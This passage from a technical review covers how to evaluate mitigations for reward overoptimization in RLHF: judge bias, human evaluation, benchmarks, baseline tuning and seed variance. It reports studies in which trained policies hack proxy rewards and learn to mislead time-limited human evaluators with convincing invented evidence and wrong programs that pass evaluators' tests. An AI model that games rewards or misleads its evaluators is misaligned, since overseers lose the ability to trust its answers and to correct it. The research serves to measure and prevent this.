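The reward and the judge can also share the error that all members of an ensemble share. In the earlier notation, the training reward is q + s + e and the judge's score is q + s + e′, where q is true quality, s is the shared error, and e and e′ are their separate errors. Training raises s because a higher s increases the reward. If true quality falls by 0.3 while the shared error rises by 0.5, the judge's score rises by 0.2.

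In a synthetic experiment, this problem arises only when someone applies the result to human judgment. Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. Coste and colleagues explain that this imitates real conditions, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The size difference doesn't correct the gold model's own faults. If the gold model overrates long answers, proxies trained on its labels learn to do the same, and the policy then earns gold reward for padding. A mitigation that suppresses the padding would improve the answers but lower the gold score.

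Language models also favor text from their own family. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts, then compared rankings because reward models use different scales. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or from models of the same lineage, higher than other reward models did. The effect was slight but statistically significant, and it persisted when they separated the reward models by training data. Earlier work had found the same preference in language models used as judges. A judge from the policy's own family may therefore give the policy a small advantage over competitors from other families.

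The proxy and the judge may share an error if both scores keep rising while the style of the responses changes sharply, as when half of the assistant's answers became lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. Using a judge from another model family, trained on different preferences, removes part of the problem. Anthropic has trained separate preference models for training and testing, which guards against errors peculiar to one sample of data. But if the annotators behind both datasets are swayed by length or a confident tone, both models will still learn that bias. Detecting it requires either a task with checkable answers or people with the time and knowledge to judge well.

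### Human judgment of successive checkpoints

The human-judged curve from Stiennon and colleagues avoids the shared-error problem more directly than a gold model can. Its human results are win rates against human-written summaries, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the reward model's scores into a predicted win rate. The gap between the two win rates at each level of optimization directly measures how far the reward model has gone wrong.

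A judge should be checked on the trained policy's own responses, because one that agrees with labelers on the starting policy's responses can do no better than chance after training. In the same study, ROUGE, an automatic metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference, agreed with labelers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models. On summaries from the policy trained with human feedback, agreement dropped to about 50%, which is chance. The reward models still agreed with labelers on 62% of those comparisons.

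Human labels can also be unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues built on an earlier project whose labelers gave high ratings to summaries that its researchers rated poorly. They gave their own labelers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and these labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. This is good agreement for the task, but two people still disagree on about one comparison in four.

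People can also become easier to fool as training proceeds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on tasks with known answers, so that human approval could be measured separately from correctness. In one task, policies with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for their choice. In the other, policies of the same size wrote short programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

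| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After training, wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Wrong programs often passed all the tests the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after training than before (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

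Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this setup. The training code cut the passages so short that, by their estimate, 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw the question, the answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Without that information, the policy cannot learn to answer correctly and the reward model cannot score answers for correctness, so training can only make the arguments more persuasive. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

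When Chandna and colleagues repaired the setting that used the general reward model, PPO raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They had also switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. When they kept those changes but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the proxy no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The original effect therefore depended on more than the cut passages. The original paper's first author replied that human judges in earlier work had also lacked the full passage, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other aids.

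The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But it covers only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the measurements of the evaluators still stand. They show that time-limited judges can approve more of a policy's answers even when the answers are no more correct. For example, if a policy is right on half of its questions, and people accept 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its approval rate is 60%. If training then makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that people accept 60% of them, approval rises to 70% with no gain in correctness.

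A team can guard against this by including questions with known answers and reporting how often judges accept wrong answers. Giving judges more time or reference material, or using expert judges, will also help, but the added expense limits how many checkpoints the team can test.

### Reward model benchmarks in place of a trained policy

Training a policy is expensive, so many papers evaluate the reward model alone. A benchmark gives the reward model responses of known quality and measures its accuracy, the share of cases in which it ranks the better response higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies trained with the reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) likewise found that reward models of similar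 accuracy can produce quite different policies.

Kim and colleagues used the degree of overoptimization to work out how to design a better benchmark. The good and bad responses should differ in little besides correctness, so that a reward model can't succeed by recognizing style. Each prompt should have many comparisons, with responses from a variety of models. But benchmarks that tracked overoptimization extremely closely were worse at predicting some aspects of downstream performance, so the researchers advise against designing a benchmark only to track overoptimization.

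*RewardBench 2* shows that a benchmark's value depends on how developers use the reward model. It has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, mathematics, safety and three other areas, and in most of them the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each choose the best of 16 responses from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, a method called best-of-n sampling. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. *RM-Bench* (2024), another reward model benchmark, also reports best-of-n results on code and mathematics as evidence of its usefulness.

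With PPO the relationship was much weaker. The team trained the same Tulu model against each of 17 reward models and averaged the resulting model's scores on nine tasks. The best-of-16 average covers a somewhat different set of tasks, so scores in that column are comparable only with each other.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
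| 3 deliberately poor models built on Tulu | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| 2 built on Tulu, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The starting policy averaged 54.1. A very low benchmark score predicted a poor policy, but among the nine reasonable reward models, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference after PPO. The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and performed best in best-of-16 sampling, yet PPO with them barely improved on the starting policy. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward model and the policy having different lineages, and found that the weak improvement persisted with a smaller KL coefficient.

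For each reward model, the PPO figures come from the best intermediate checkpoint across several settings. This is a fair way to compare what each reward model can achieve, but it leaves out any decline after the peak. Two reward models with the same figure could differ greatly in how quickly a policy overoptimizes them.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give a mathematical reason why an accurate reward model can teach poorly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but a policy learns from the differences between them. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses a policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from, even if every pair is in the right order. The relevant quantity is V, the variance of the reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt, averaged across prompts. Razin and colleagues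 prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Suppose a policy writes a good answer half the time and a poor one otherwise. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them correctly, with a variance of 0.0001. One that scores them 0.9 and 0.1 has 1,600 times the variance, 0.16, which reduces the lower bound on training time by a factor of almost 12. Multiplying all the scores by a constant also changes the variance, so this comparison is meaningful only if the two reward models have the same overall scale. Even then, the first model could have low variance if its scores differ widely only for responses the policy almost never writes.

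The same reward model can produce high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no ranking of reward models holds for every policy. This may partly explain why the Tulu policy improved so little when trained with the Llama-based reward models. The proofs assume exact gradients, and some also assume a simplified policy, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some experiments, training on a proxy with higher variance produced a better policy than training on the true reward.

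Slow learning can also be mistaken for resistance to overoptimization. Capping the reward or averaging several reward models can narrow the differences between scores, which slows learning. The policy may then show no decline after a fixed number of steps only because its true quality has not yet peaked. The sign of this is a proxy reward that is still climbing steadily when the run ends but is lower than the baseline's. Extending the run until true quality has clearly peaked removes the doubt.

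### Why equal KL divergence is not equal optimization

Many papers plot quality against KL divergence and compare methods at the same divergence. This assumes that a nat of divergence represents the same amount of optimization for every method. Gao and colleagues found otherwise when they compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n.

Divergence can grow a lot without affecting quality. Suppose a starting model uses each of two equally good wordings half the time, and training makes it always use the first. The probability of that wording doubles, which adds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten independent changes of this kind add 6.9 nats, as much as best-of-n sampling with n of about 2,800.

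Response length also distorts the divergence axis, because a response's divergence is the sum of its tokens' contributions. At an average of 0.05 nats per token, a 100-token response has a divergence of 5 nats and a 230-token response has 11.5. A method that shortens responses therefore moves left on the plot even if the average divergence per token stays the same.

The proxy reward is a better axis when the methods share a reward model, but an ensemble and a single model, or a capped and an uncapped reward, produce scores that mean different things. Other axes can help interpret a result, such as response length, which the study of ODIN, a method for separating length from quality in the reward, plots against score. For choosing a method, it is most useful to compare the quality each one reaches at its best stopping point with the quality it reaches where a developer without access to the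 final judge would have stopped.

### A checklist for a paper's evaluation section

- Average response length for every method, with a comparison at equal length.
- A final judge from a different model family than the reward model, trained on different preferences, with its agreement with people measured on the trained policies' responses.
- Human comparisons at several checkpoints, including at least one past the apparent peak.
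- Some tasks with known answers, reporting both correctness and how often the judges accept wrong answers.
- Results from a policy trained with reinforcement learning, if the claim concerns reinforcement learning.
- Runs long enough for each method's quality to peak, with results on more than the KL axis.

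## Checking the gain against a tuned baseline

Even when an independent judge confirms that a mitigation produced better answers, the gain may come from a poorly tuned baseline. Researchers have more reason to tune their new method than to tune the baseline, which may then lose because its KL coefficient was too small or its run lasted too long.

To give the baseline the same search as the mitigation, researchers have to tune its KL coefficient, learning rate, clipping thresholds (limits on how large a reward can be or how far one update can move the policy), any length penalty, and stopping point. They should also select both methods' configurations using the same validation signal, such as an independent judge's scores on prompts held out of the final test. Selecting the baseline by its proxy reward would favor overoptimized runs, so the search would make the baseline worse.

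### Where each run stops

The stopping point alone can create or hide most of a gain. With the earlier example's values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, d(α − βd), peaks at a gold reward of 0.625 at distance d = 2.5. Suppose one mitigation halves β, which moves the peak to d = 5 and raises it to 1.25, while another leaves the curve unchanged and only halves the distance the policy covers in a given number of steps.

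| Stopping point | Baseline | Mitigation that halves β | Mitigation that halves the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the baseline reaches d = 1 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| When the baseline reaches d = 5 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| Each method at its own peak | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Halving β gains 1.25 at d = 5, where the baseline has lost all its earlier gains. The gain is only 0.625 over a baseline that stopped at its peak, and 0.05 if both methods stop at d = 1. The slower method also appears to gain about 0.63 in the long run, as much as halving β genuinely gains over a tuned baseline, but this advantage disappears once the baseline stops at its peak.

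Best-of-n sampling can't reach d = 5 in practice, because it would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. With 60,000 samples, d is 3.16 and halving β gives a gold reward of 1.08, which is 0.50 above the baseline at the same n and 0.46 above the baseline's peak.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give both comparisons for a real mitigation, which they call SignCert-PO. It builds on a type of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several responses to a prompt and each response's advantage, A, is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, which means that a wrong sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction. The method measures how far the weights of the reward model's last layer would have to move to flip the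 sign:

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Here h is the list of features that the reward model computes for the response, and h̄ is the group's average. The algorithm then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious it is. Suppose two responses each have an advantage of 1, but their features lie at distances of 1 and 4 from the average. Their values of Δ are 1 and 0.25, so with ε = 0.2 the responses keep 80% and 20% of their advantage. If Δ is smaller than ε, the multiplier is negative and the update reverses direction.

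In one experiment, Pythia policies with 1 billion parameters learned to summarize Reddit posts, and an 8-billion-parameter gold model compared their summaries with human-written ones. After 2,000 steps, the SignCert-PO policy won 60.0% of its comparisons and the baseline won 21.0%, a gap of 39 points. At their peaks, they won 62.1% and 55.8%, a gap of 6.3 points. About five sixths of the final gap therefore comes from the baseline's decline after its peak.

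The smaller gap still favors the new method. Its final policy also beats the baseline's best checkpoint by 4.2 points, as the researchers note when discussing early stopping. Finding that checkpoint requires a gold model, so a developer with a weaker signal for when to stop training would get less than 55.8% from the baseline.

### The range and budget of the search

Tuning the baseline can also mean stopping before the first step, which leaves the starting policy unchanged, so a tuned baseline should never finish below that policy. The next table gives Ono and colleagues' win rates at the end of training and the number of KL coefficients they tried for the baseline. AlpacaFarm is a benchmark of general instructions, and the policies come from the open Pythia and Qwen2.5 families.

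| Task | Policy | Starting policy | Baseline | SignCert-PO | KL coefficients tried for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% | 6 |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% | 6 |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% | 1 |
| Reddit summaries | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 1 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% | 6 |
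| AlpacaFarm | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% | 1 |

On AlpacaFarm, both baselines finished below the policy they started from. SignCert-PO gained 21.7 and 8.5 points over those baselines, but only 10.8 and 2.9 over the starting policy. On Reddit summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, where the baseline did well, SignCert-PO gained nothing over it.

For the larger policies, the researchers also tuned SignCert-PO more than the baseline. They tried six values of the setting that controls ε, but only one KL coefficient for the baseline because compute was limited. Every method used the same learning rate. They chose settings by the same figure they report, the gold model's win rate on the evaluation prompts, which favors a method with more configurations to choose from (the next section covers selection among many runs).

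A grid can also skip the best values. For the two smaller policies, the KL coefficients tried for SignCert-PO's baseline included 0.01 and 0.1 but nothing in between. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) searched from 0.03 to 0.08 on the same summarization task, with the same size of Pythia policy and the same gold model. Its ordinary KL-penalized baseline reached 62.2%, slightly more than SignCert-PO's final score. The two results are not directly comparable, because its reward model learned from 278,496 comparisons and SignCert-PO's from about 116,000, and Ono and colleagues found that SignCert-PO's advantage narrowed with more preference data. But because of the gap in the grid, we don't know how well SignCert-PO's baseline could have done.

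Rival mitigations need tuning too. In the same 1-billion-parameter experiment, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble from Coste and colleagues won only 6.1% of comparisons, less than the starting policy. This is weak evidence against ensembles in general. The ensemble had three members of 410 million parameters each, and replacing them with three of 1 billion did not help, but Coste and colleagues had found four members noticeably better than three. The 6.1% was also measured at the end of a long run, when the policy may have been far past its peak.

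### Penalizing steep rewards

Ackermann and colleagues gave their baselines a more even search. Their method rests on the idea that reward hacking often exploits a narrow peak in the proxy reward, where a small change to the policy would lose much of the score. If J(φ) is the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters φ, gradient regularization maximizes

J(φ) − γ‖∇J(φ)‖²

The gradient ∇J points in the direction in which the reward rises fastest, its length measures the steepness, and γ sets the strength of the penalty on that steepness. To apply the penalty, the algorithm computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly along it and computes the gradient again. It then uses the difference between the two gradients to correct the update. In one experiment on mathematics, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds that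 generating the responses took. The researchers acknowledge that a proxy reward could also be wrong over broad regions, and that the method might then steer the policy toward them.

They compared the method with a KL penalty and with reference resets, a variant of the penalty that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. GPT-4.1 Nano labeled the preference data and judged the final responses. The team stopped each run early, based on its win rate. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, they repeated the pipeline three times, with new fine-tuning, preference data, reward models and tuning. The table gives the win rates on AlpacaFarm.

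| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B, run 1 | 1.5B, run 2 | 1.5B, run 3 | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% | 59.2% |

The paper's main comparison reports only run 2 for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Averaged over the three runs, gradient regularization leads the KL penalty by 2.2 points and reference resets by 2.0. In run 3, which had the most accurate reward model, resets won 42.4% of comparisons, ahead of gradient regularization, which won 40.2%. Gradient regularization still led the KL penalty by 1.7 points. A better reward model leaves less hacking to prevent, so a developer with a strong one should expect a smaller gain from gradient regularization than the average suggests.

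The search covered three learning rates for each method at 1.5 billion parameters. Gradient regularization did best at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the others at 3 × 10⁻⁶, so a single rate would have put one side at a disadvantage. At the two smaller sizes, the search covered five coefficients for the KL penalty, and the paper lists three strengths for gradient regularization. But it gives 0.03 as the best strength at 1.5 billion parameters, which is not on that list, so the search for gradient regularization was somewhat wider than the list shows.

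Gradient regularization had its largest lead over the KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, 6.4 points, at 3 billion parameters. At that size, the penalty was tested with only two coefficients and gradient regularization with one strength. With so few settings, we can't tell whether the lead grew because the model was larger or because the KL coefficient was poorly chosen.

The margins were even larger when a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded answers to school mathematics problems. With gradient regularization, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached a true accuracy of 41.0%, compared with 24.2% under the KL penalty. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 67.8%, compared with 55.5%. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either method here. They tried two learning rates for gradient regularization but report no such trial for the KL penalty. These results show that gradient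 regularization works well with settings from another task, but not how it compares with a tuned KL penalty.

The team was more thorough in testing whether reference resets are just a weaker KL penalty. With a coefficient of β, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward r has probabilities proportional to

π_ref × exp(r/β)

After k rounds with resets, the exponents add up to kr/β, the same as in a single run with a coefficient of β/k. For example, five rounds at 0.3 should end at the same policy as one run at 0.06. When the researchers compared these two settings, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Gradually lowering the coefficient during a run beat any fixed value but did not match resets.

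This makes it unlikely that a weaker penalty explains the benefit of resets on summarization. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, from 68.5% to 76.4% for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for the smallest Qwen policy. They did not improve the win rate of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, whose KL-penalized baseline already won 82.5% of comparisons.

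### Tuning after a change to the reward model

A new reward model changes the scale and spread of the scores, so PPO settings that suited the old one may not suit the new one. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared reward models over a wide range of PPO settings. Its method gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and trains their sum to predict people's choices. Extra loss terms train the length output to correlate with token count and the quality output not to. Only the quality output is then used as the reward.

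The change made the reward model less dependent on response length and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.2%. On held-out comparisons where people had chosen the shorter response, accuracy rose from 39.3% to 45.4%. Where they had chosen the longer one, it fell from 86.8% to 82.4%. Both reward models were tuned with the same search over three learning rates.

The policy and the reward models all started from Vicuna-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The PPO search used the following values.

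| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| KL coefficient | 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Clipping threshold for updates | 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Cap on the reward | none, 2, 4 |
| Responses collected before each round of updates | 32, 64, 256 |

The full grid has 324 combinations, but the researchers did not finish those with the lowest KL coefficient. One run took about 11 hours on eight A100 GPUs, so all 324 would take about 28,500 GPU-hours. The researchers also tried four strengths of length penalty for the baseline. They repeated the comparison with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm.

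They evaluated up to three checkpoints per run: step 500, the last step (702) and the one with the highest reward on held-out prompts. GPT-4 compared the responses to 300 prompts with those of the starting policy, and the team calculated

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / prompts

A policy with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties would score 70. To allow for the judge's length bias, the researchers plotted each checkpoint's score against its average response length. They drew a front for each method, which shows the highest score any of its configurations reached at each length.

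Tuning improved the baseline. A smaller clipping threshold for updates raised its front by about 2.5 points when the reward had no cap. A suitable cap and the length penalty also helped. But the settings interacted, so with a cap in place, the best clipping threshold was harder to identify and the KL coefficient had little effect. The team found no simple rule for choosing the settings, and tuning them all together gave the strongest baseline results.

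ODIN still had the higher front with both algorithms at every average length of 210 tokens or more; the starting policy averaged 220. The baseline's front drew on a larger search, which makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of two single runs. The paper plots the remaining gap but gives no numerical margin. Eight students also compared responses to 60 prompts from models with similar average lengths. They did this at three lengths and preferred ODIN's responses to the length-penalized baseline's at all three.

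The differences on standard benchmarks were small. At average lengths of 230, 245 and 260 tokens, ODIN's policies scored 0.7 to 1.0 points higher on TruthfulQA than the ordinary reward model's policies. Chen and colleagues write that ODIN's policies could do better at every length, but at 260 tokens the ordinary reward model's policy scored slightly higher on two of the four benchmarks.

Adversarial training also changes the reward model, by teaching it to resist manipulated text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, altered responses by scrambling characters and words, swapping tokens or inserting unrelated sentences. If an altered response y′ scored higher than the original y, the training loss increased by

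w × (r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

where w sets the strength of the correction. They combined this with small worst-case changes to the model's internal representation of each token. They report that the resulting reward models reduced reward hacking and produced better-aligned policies, in runs with two KL coefficients.

Testing two coefficients can show whether an advantage depends on one particular penalty, but two are too few to find the best setting for each reward model. A more robust reward model may work best with a smaller penalty, since the policy can move further before it reaches outputs that the reward model scores wrongly. Tamber and colleagues used loss on held-out data to choose the strength of their adversarial training. Held-out loss may predict overoptimization poorly, as it did in Coste and colleagues' experiment.

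### Differences that disappear with equal tuning

The most systematic test of tuned baselines comes from research in a related field, direct alignment algorithms, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against a reference model. Many later papers changed DPO's formula and reported improvements.

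*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight direct alignment algorithms under one protocol. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage and lacked the parameter β, which scales the preference signal. The researchers gave both a separate fine-tuning stage and a β. They then searched at least six values of β and four learning rates, or at least 24 combinations, for each algorithm in each main setting. The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

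After tuning, many of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and every algorithm did about as well as DPO or worse. It made little difference whether the algorithm measured a response's probability against a reference model or against the probability of not producing that response. Adding a β to ORPO and ASFT, to match the other algorithms, improved both.

The one remaining difference was that pairwise algorithms did better than pointwise ones. Pairwise algorithms train on the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, while pointwise ones raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's independently. If some feature of a prompt adds the same amount to both scores, it cancels out of the gap but still affects each score. Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference between the algorithms to prompt-specific biases of this kind, and found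 that it appeared mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

This comparison tests preference optimizers, so it is only indirect evidence about mitigations for reward overoptimization. Comparing a tuned new mitigation with a less tuned old one could produce the same false differences. Some differences between the optimizers remained even after a large search.

### The value of needing less tuning

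A mitigation may be worth having even if a tuned baseline matches it, because tuning costs money. The ODIN grid was expensive for a 7-billion-parameter policy, and a developer can't run hundreds of full trials of a much larger one. Suppose a tenth of the baseline's settings work well, compared with half of the new method's. A developer who tries three settings at random has a 27% chance of finding a good one for the baseline and an 88% chance for the new method. With 30 tries, the advantage nearly disappears, because the chances rise to 96% and almost 100%.

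The new method may also be less sensitive to the stopping point. On the best-of-n curve, a policy keeps at least 90% of the peak gold reward as long as d is within about 32% of its best value. For the baseline above, that means stopping between d = 1.7 and 3.3, and halving β widens the range to 3.4–6.6. The difference was much larger in practice for Ono and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter policies. SignCert-PO lost 2.1 points by running to the end instead of stopping at the best point, while the baseline lost 34.8.

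Showing that a mitigation is easier to use requires a different comparison. Researchers should fix the default settings of both methods in advance, preferably on another task or a smaller model, and then report the quality each method reaches after one trial, three trials and so on. The count should include trials used to search over the mitigation's own settings. A higher score after three trials would show that the mitigation is easier to use, even if the baseline catches up after 30.

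The methods differ in how well they support this argument. ODIN adds no settings to reinforcement learning, and Chen and colleagues left the two weights in its reward model loss at 1 without extensive tuning. Ackermann and colleagues kept one of gradient regularization's two settings fixed throughout but had to tune the other, γ, for RLHF, as they did the KL coefficient. SignCert-PO adds a setting and still needs a KL penalty. When the KL coefficient was 0.001, its gold reward collapsed along with the baseline's.

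## Checking the gain against random variation and selective reporting

Training runs that differ only in their random seed vary in quality, so a mitigation can beat a tuned baseline by luck. Published gains are especially likely to be partly luck, because researchers choose which runs, checkpoints and benchmarks to report.

### Sources of variation

Chance affects a reported win rate in at least six ways, and each takes a different kind of repetition to measure.

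| Source | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Evaluate the same policy on other prompts |
| Sampled responses | Sample again from the same policy |
| Judge | Ask the judge again, or use another judge |
| Policy seed | Repeat the reinforcement learning with the same reward model |
| Reward model seed | Retrain the reward model on the same preferences, then the policy |
| Preference data | Collect new comparisons, then retrain both models |

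The usual error bar covers only the prompts. If a policy wins a share p of n comparisons, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

AlpacaEval, a widely used set of instructions, has 805 prompts. At a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 1.8 points and the 95% interval extends about 3.5 points on either side. A hundred times as many prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.18 points, but it would still apply to only one trained policy, and a policy trained from a different seed might score 3 points lower. Sampling again from the same checkpoint has the same limitation, because a new decoding seed changes the responses but not the weights.

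*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) measured how much results vary when a model is retrained, which the usual error bar leaves out. The researchers fine-tuned a model several times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed, which set the order of the data and some of the initial weights. To remove sampling noise, they had every model always choose the most probable next token. The variation from retraining was roughly twice as large as the usually reported error. Some of the project's earlier comparisons had treated differences smaller than this variation as real.

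Changing only the training seed can also miss much of the variation. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) combined three independent draws of training data with eight seeds. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance in each of three settings. The rest came from the data draw and unexplained differences between runs.

In RLHF, the reward model adds another source of variation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter reward models and used them to pick the best of 64 Reddit summaries. On average, a reward model scored its own choices 2.88, while models from the same pretraining run scored them 2.63 and models from other pretraining runs scored them 2.35. A policy trained against one reward model therefore learns some of that model's individual errors, and its results may not carry over to another reward model.

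Suppose a team draws D preference datasets, trains R reward models on each, and trains S policies against each reward model. Leaving out evaluation noise, the variance of the average gain is

σ_D²/D + σ_R²/(D × R) + σ_S²/(D × R × S)

where the three σ values are the standard deviations that come from the dataset, the reward model seed and the policy seed. Take invented values of 2, 1.5 and 1 points. Three policy seeds with one reward model give a true standard error of 2.6 points, but the spread across those seeds suggests only 0.6. Repeating the whole pipeline three times takes the same number of policy runs and reduces the true standard error to 1.6 points.

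### How many runs a gain needs

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the gain, Δ, relative to σ, the standard deviation between runs of one method. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

n = 15.7 × σ²/Δ²

runs. If σ is 2 points, a 2-point gain takes about 16 runs per method, and a 1-point gain takes four times as many. The formula is too optimistic for very small experiments, which have to estimate the spread from the same few runs. The next table allows for this and gives the smallest gain that an experiment would detect 80% of the time.

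| Seeds per method | σ = 1 point | σ = 2 points | σ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 15 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 24 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 4.1 |

With three seeds and a spread of 2 points, an experiment can reliably detect only gains of about 6 points.

The variation between seeds differs widely across experiments. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that detecting gains of 5, 3 and 2 points takes 16, 44 and 99 seeds per method, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. Variation was mostly smaller in other experiments. *SD-Search* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models to answer questions by searching, and accuracy varied by 0.8 points over five seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which used three seeds at each model size, coding accuracy varied by 0.7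 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and by half a point or less at 32 billion. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) reports standard deviations mostly between 1 and 3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, but one on coding reached 6.9. A spread of 2 points is a reasonable assumption for planning, but a team using a learned reward model needs to measure its own.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation between runs. If their standard deviation is 2 points, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 1 to 12.6 points. More runs can also reveal patterns that don't show in a small sample. In one setting in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, the results formed two clusters, which became visible only with the tenth seed.

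Pairing reduces the number of runs needed. In each repetition, both methods use the same preference data, reward model and prompts, and the analysis uses the difference between their scores, which can vary much less than the scores themselves. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated their pipeline three times at 1.5 billion parameters, the win rate under the KL penalty ranged from 25.1% to 38.5%, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The win rate under gradient regularization was higher by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points, and these differences had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points.

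The average lead of 2.2 points has a 95% interval from −0.1 to 4.4, which just includes zero, so the three repetitions do not quite rule out chance. Against reference resets, the leads were 6.0, 2.1 and −2.2 points. The 95% interval for their average runs from about −8 to 12, so the comparison provides very little evidence about which of the two methods is better.

### Seeds in the mitigation papers

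The main mitigation papers used between one and eight seeds, and an open reproduction of the Reddit summarization pipeline used four.

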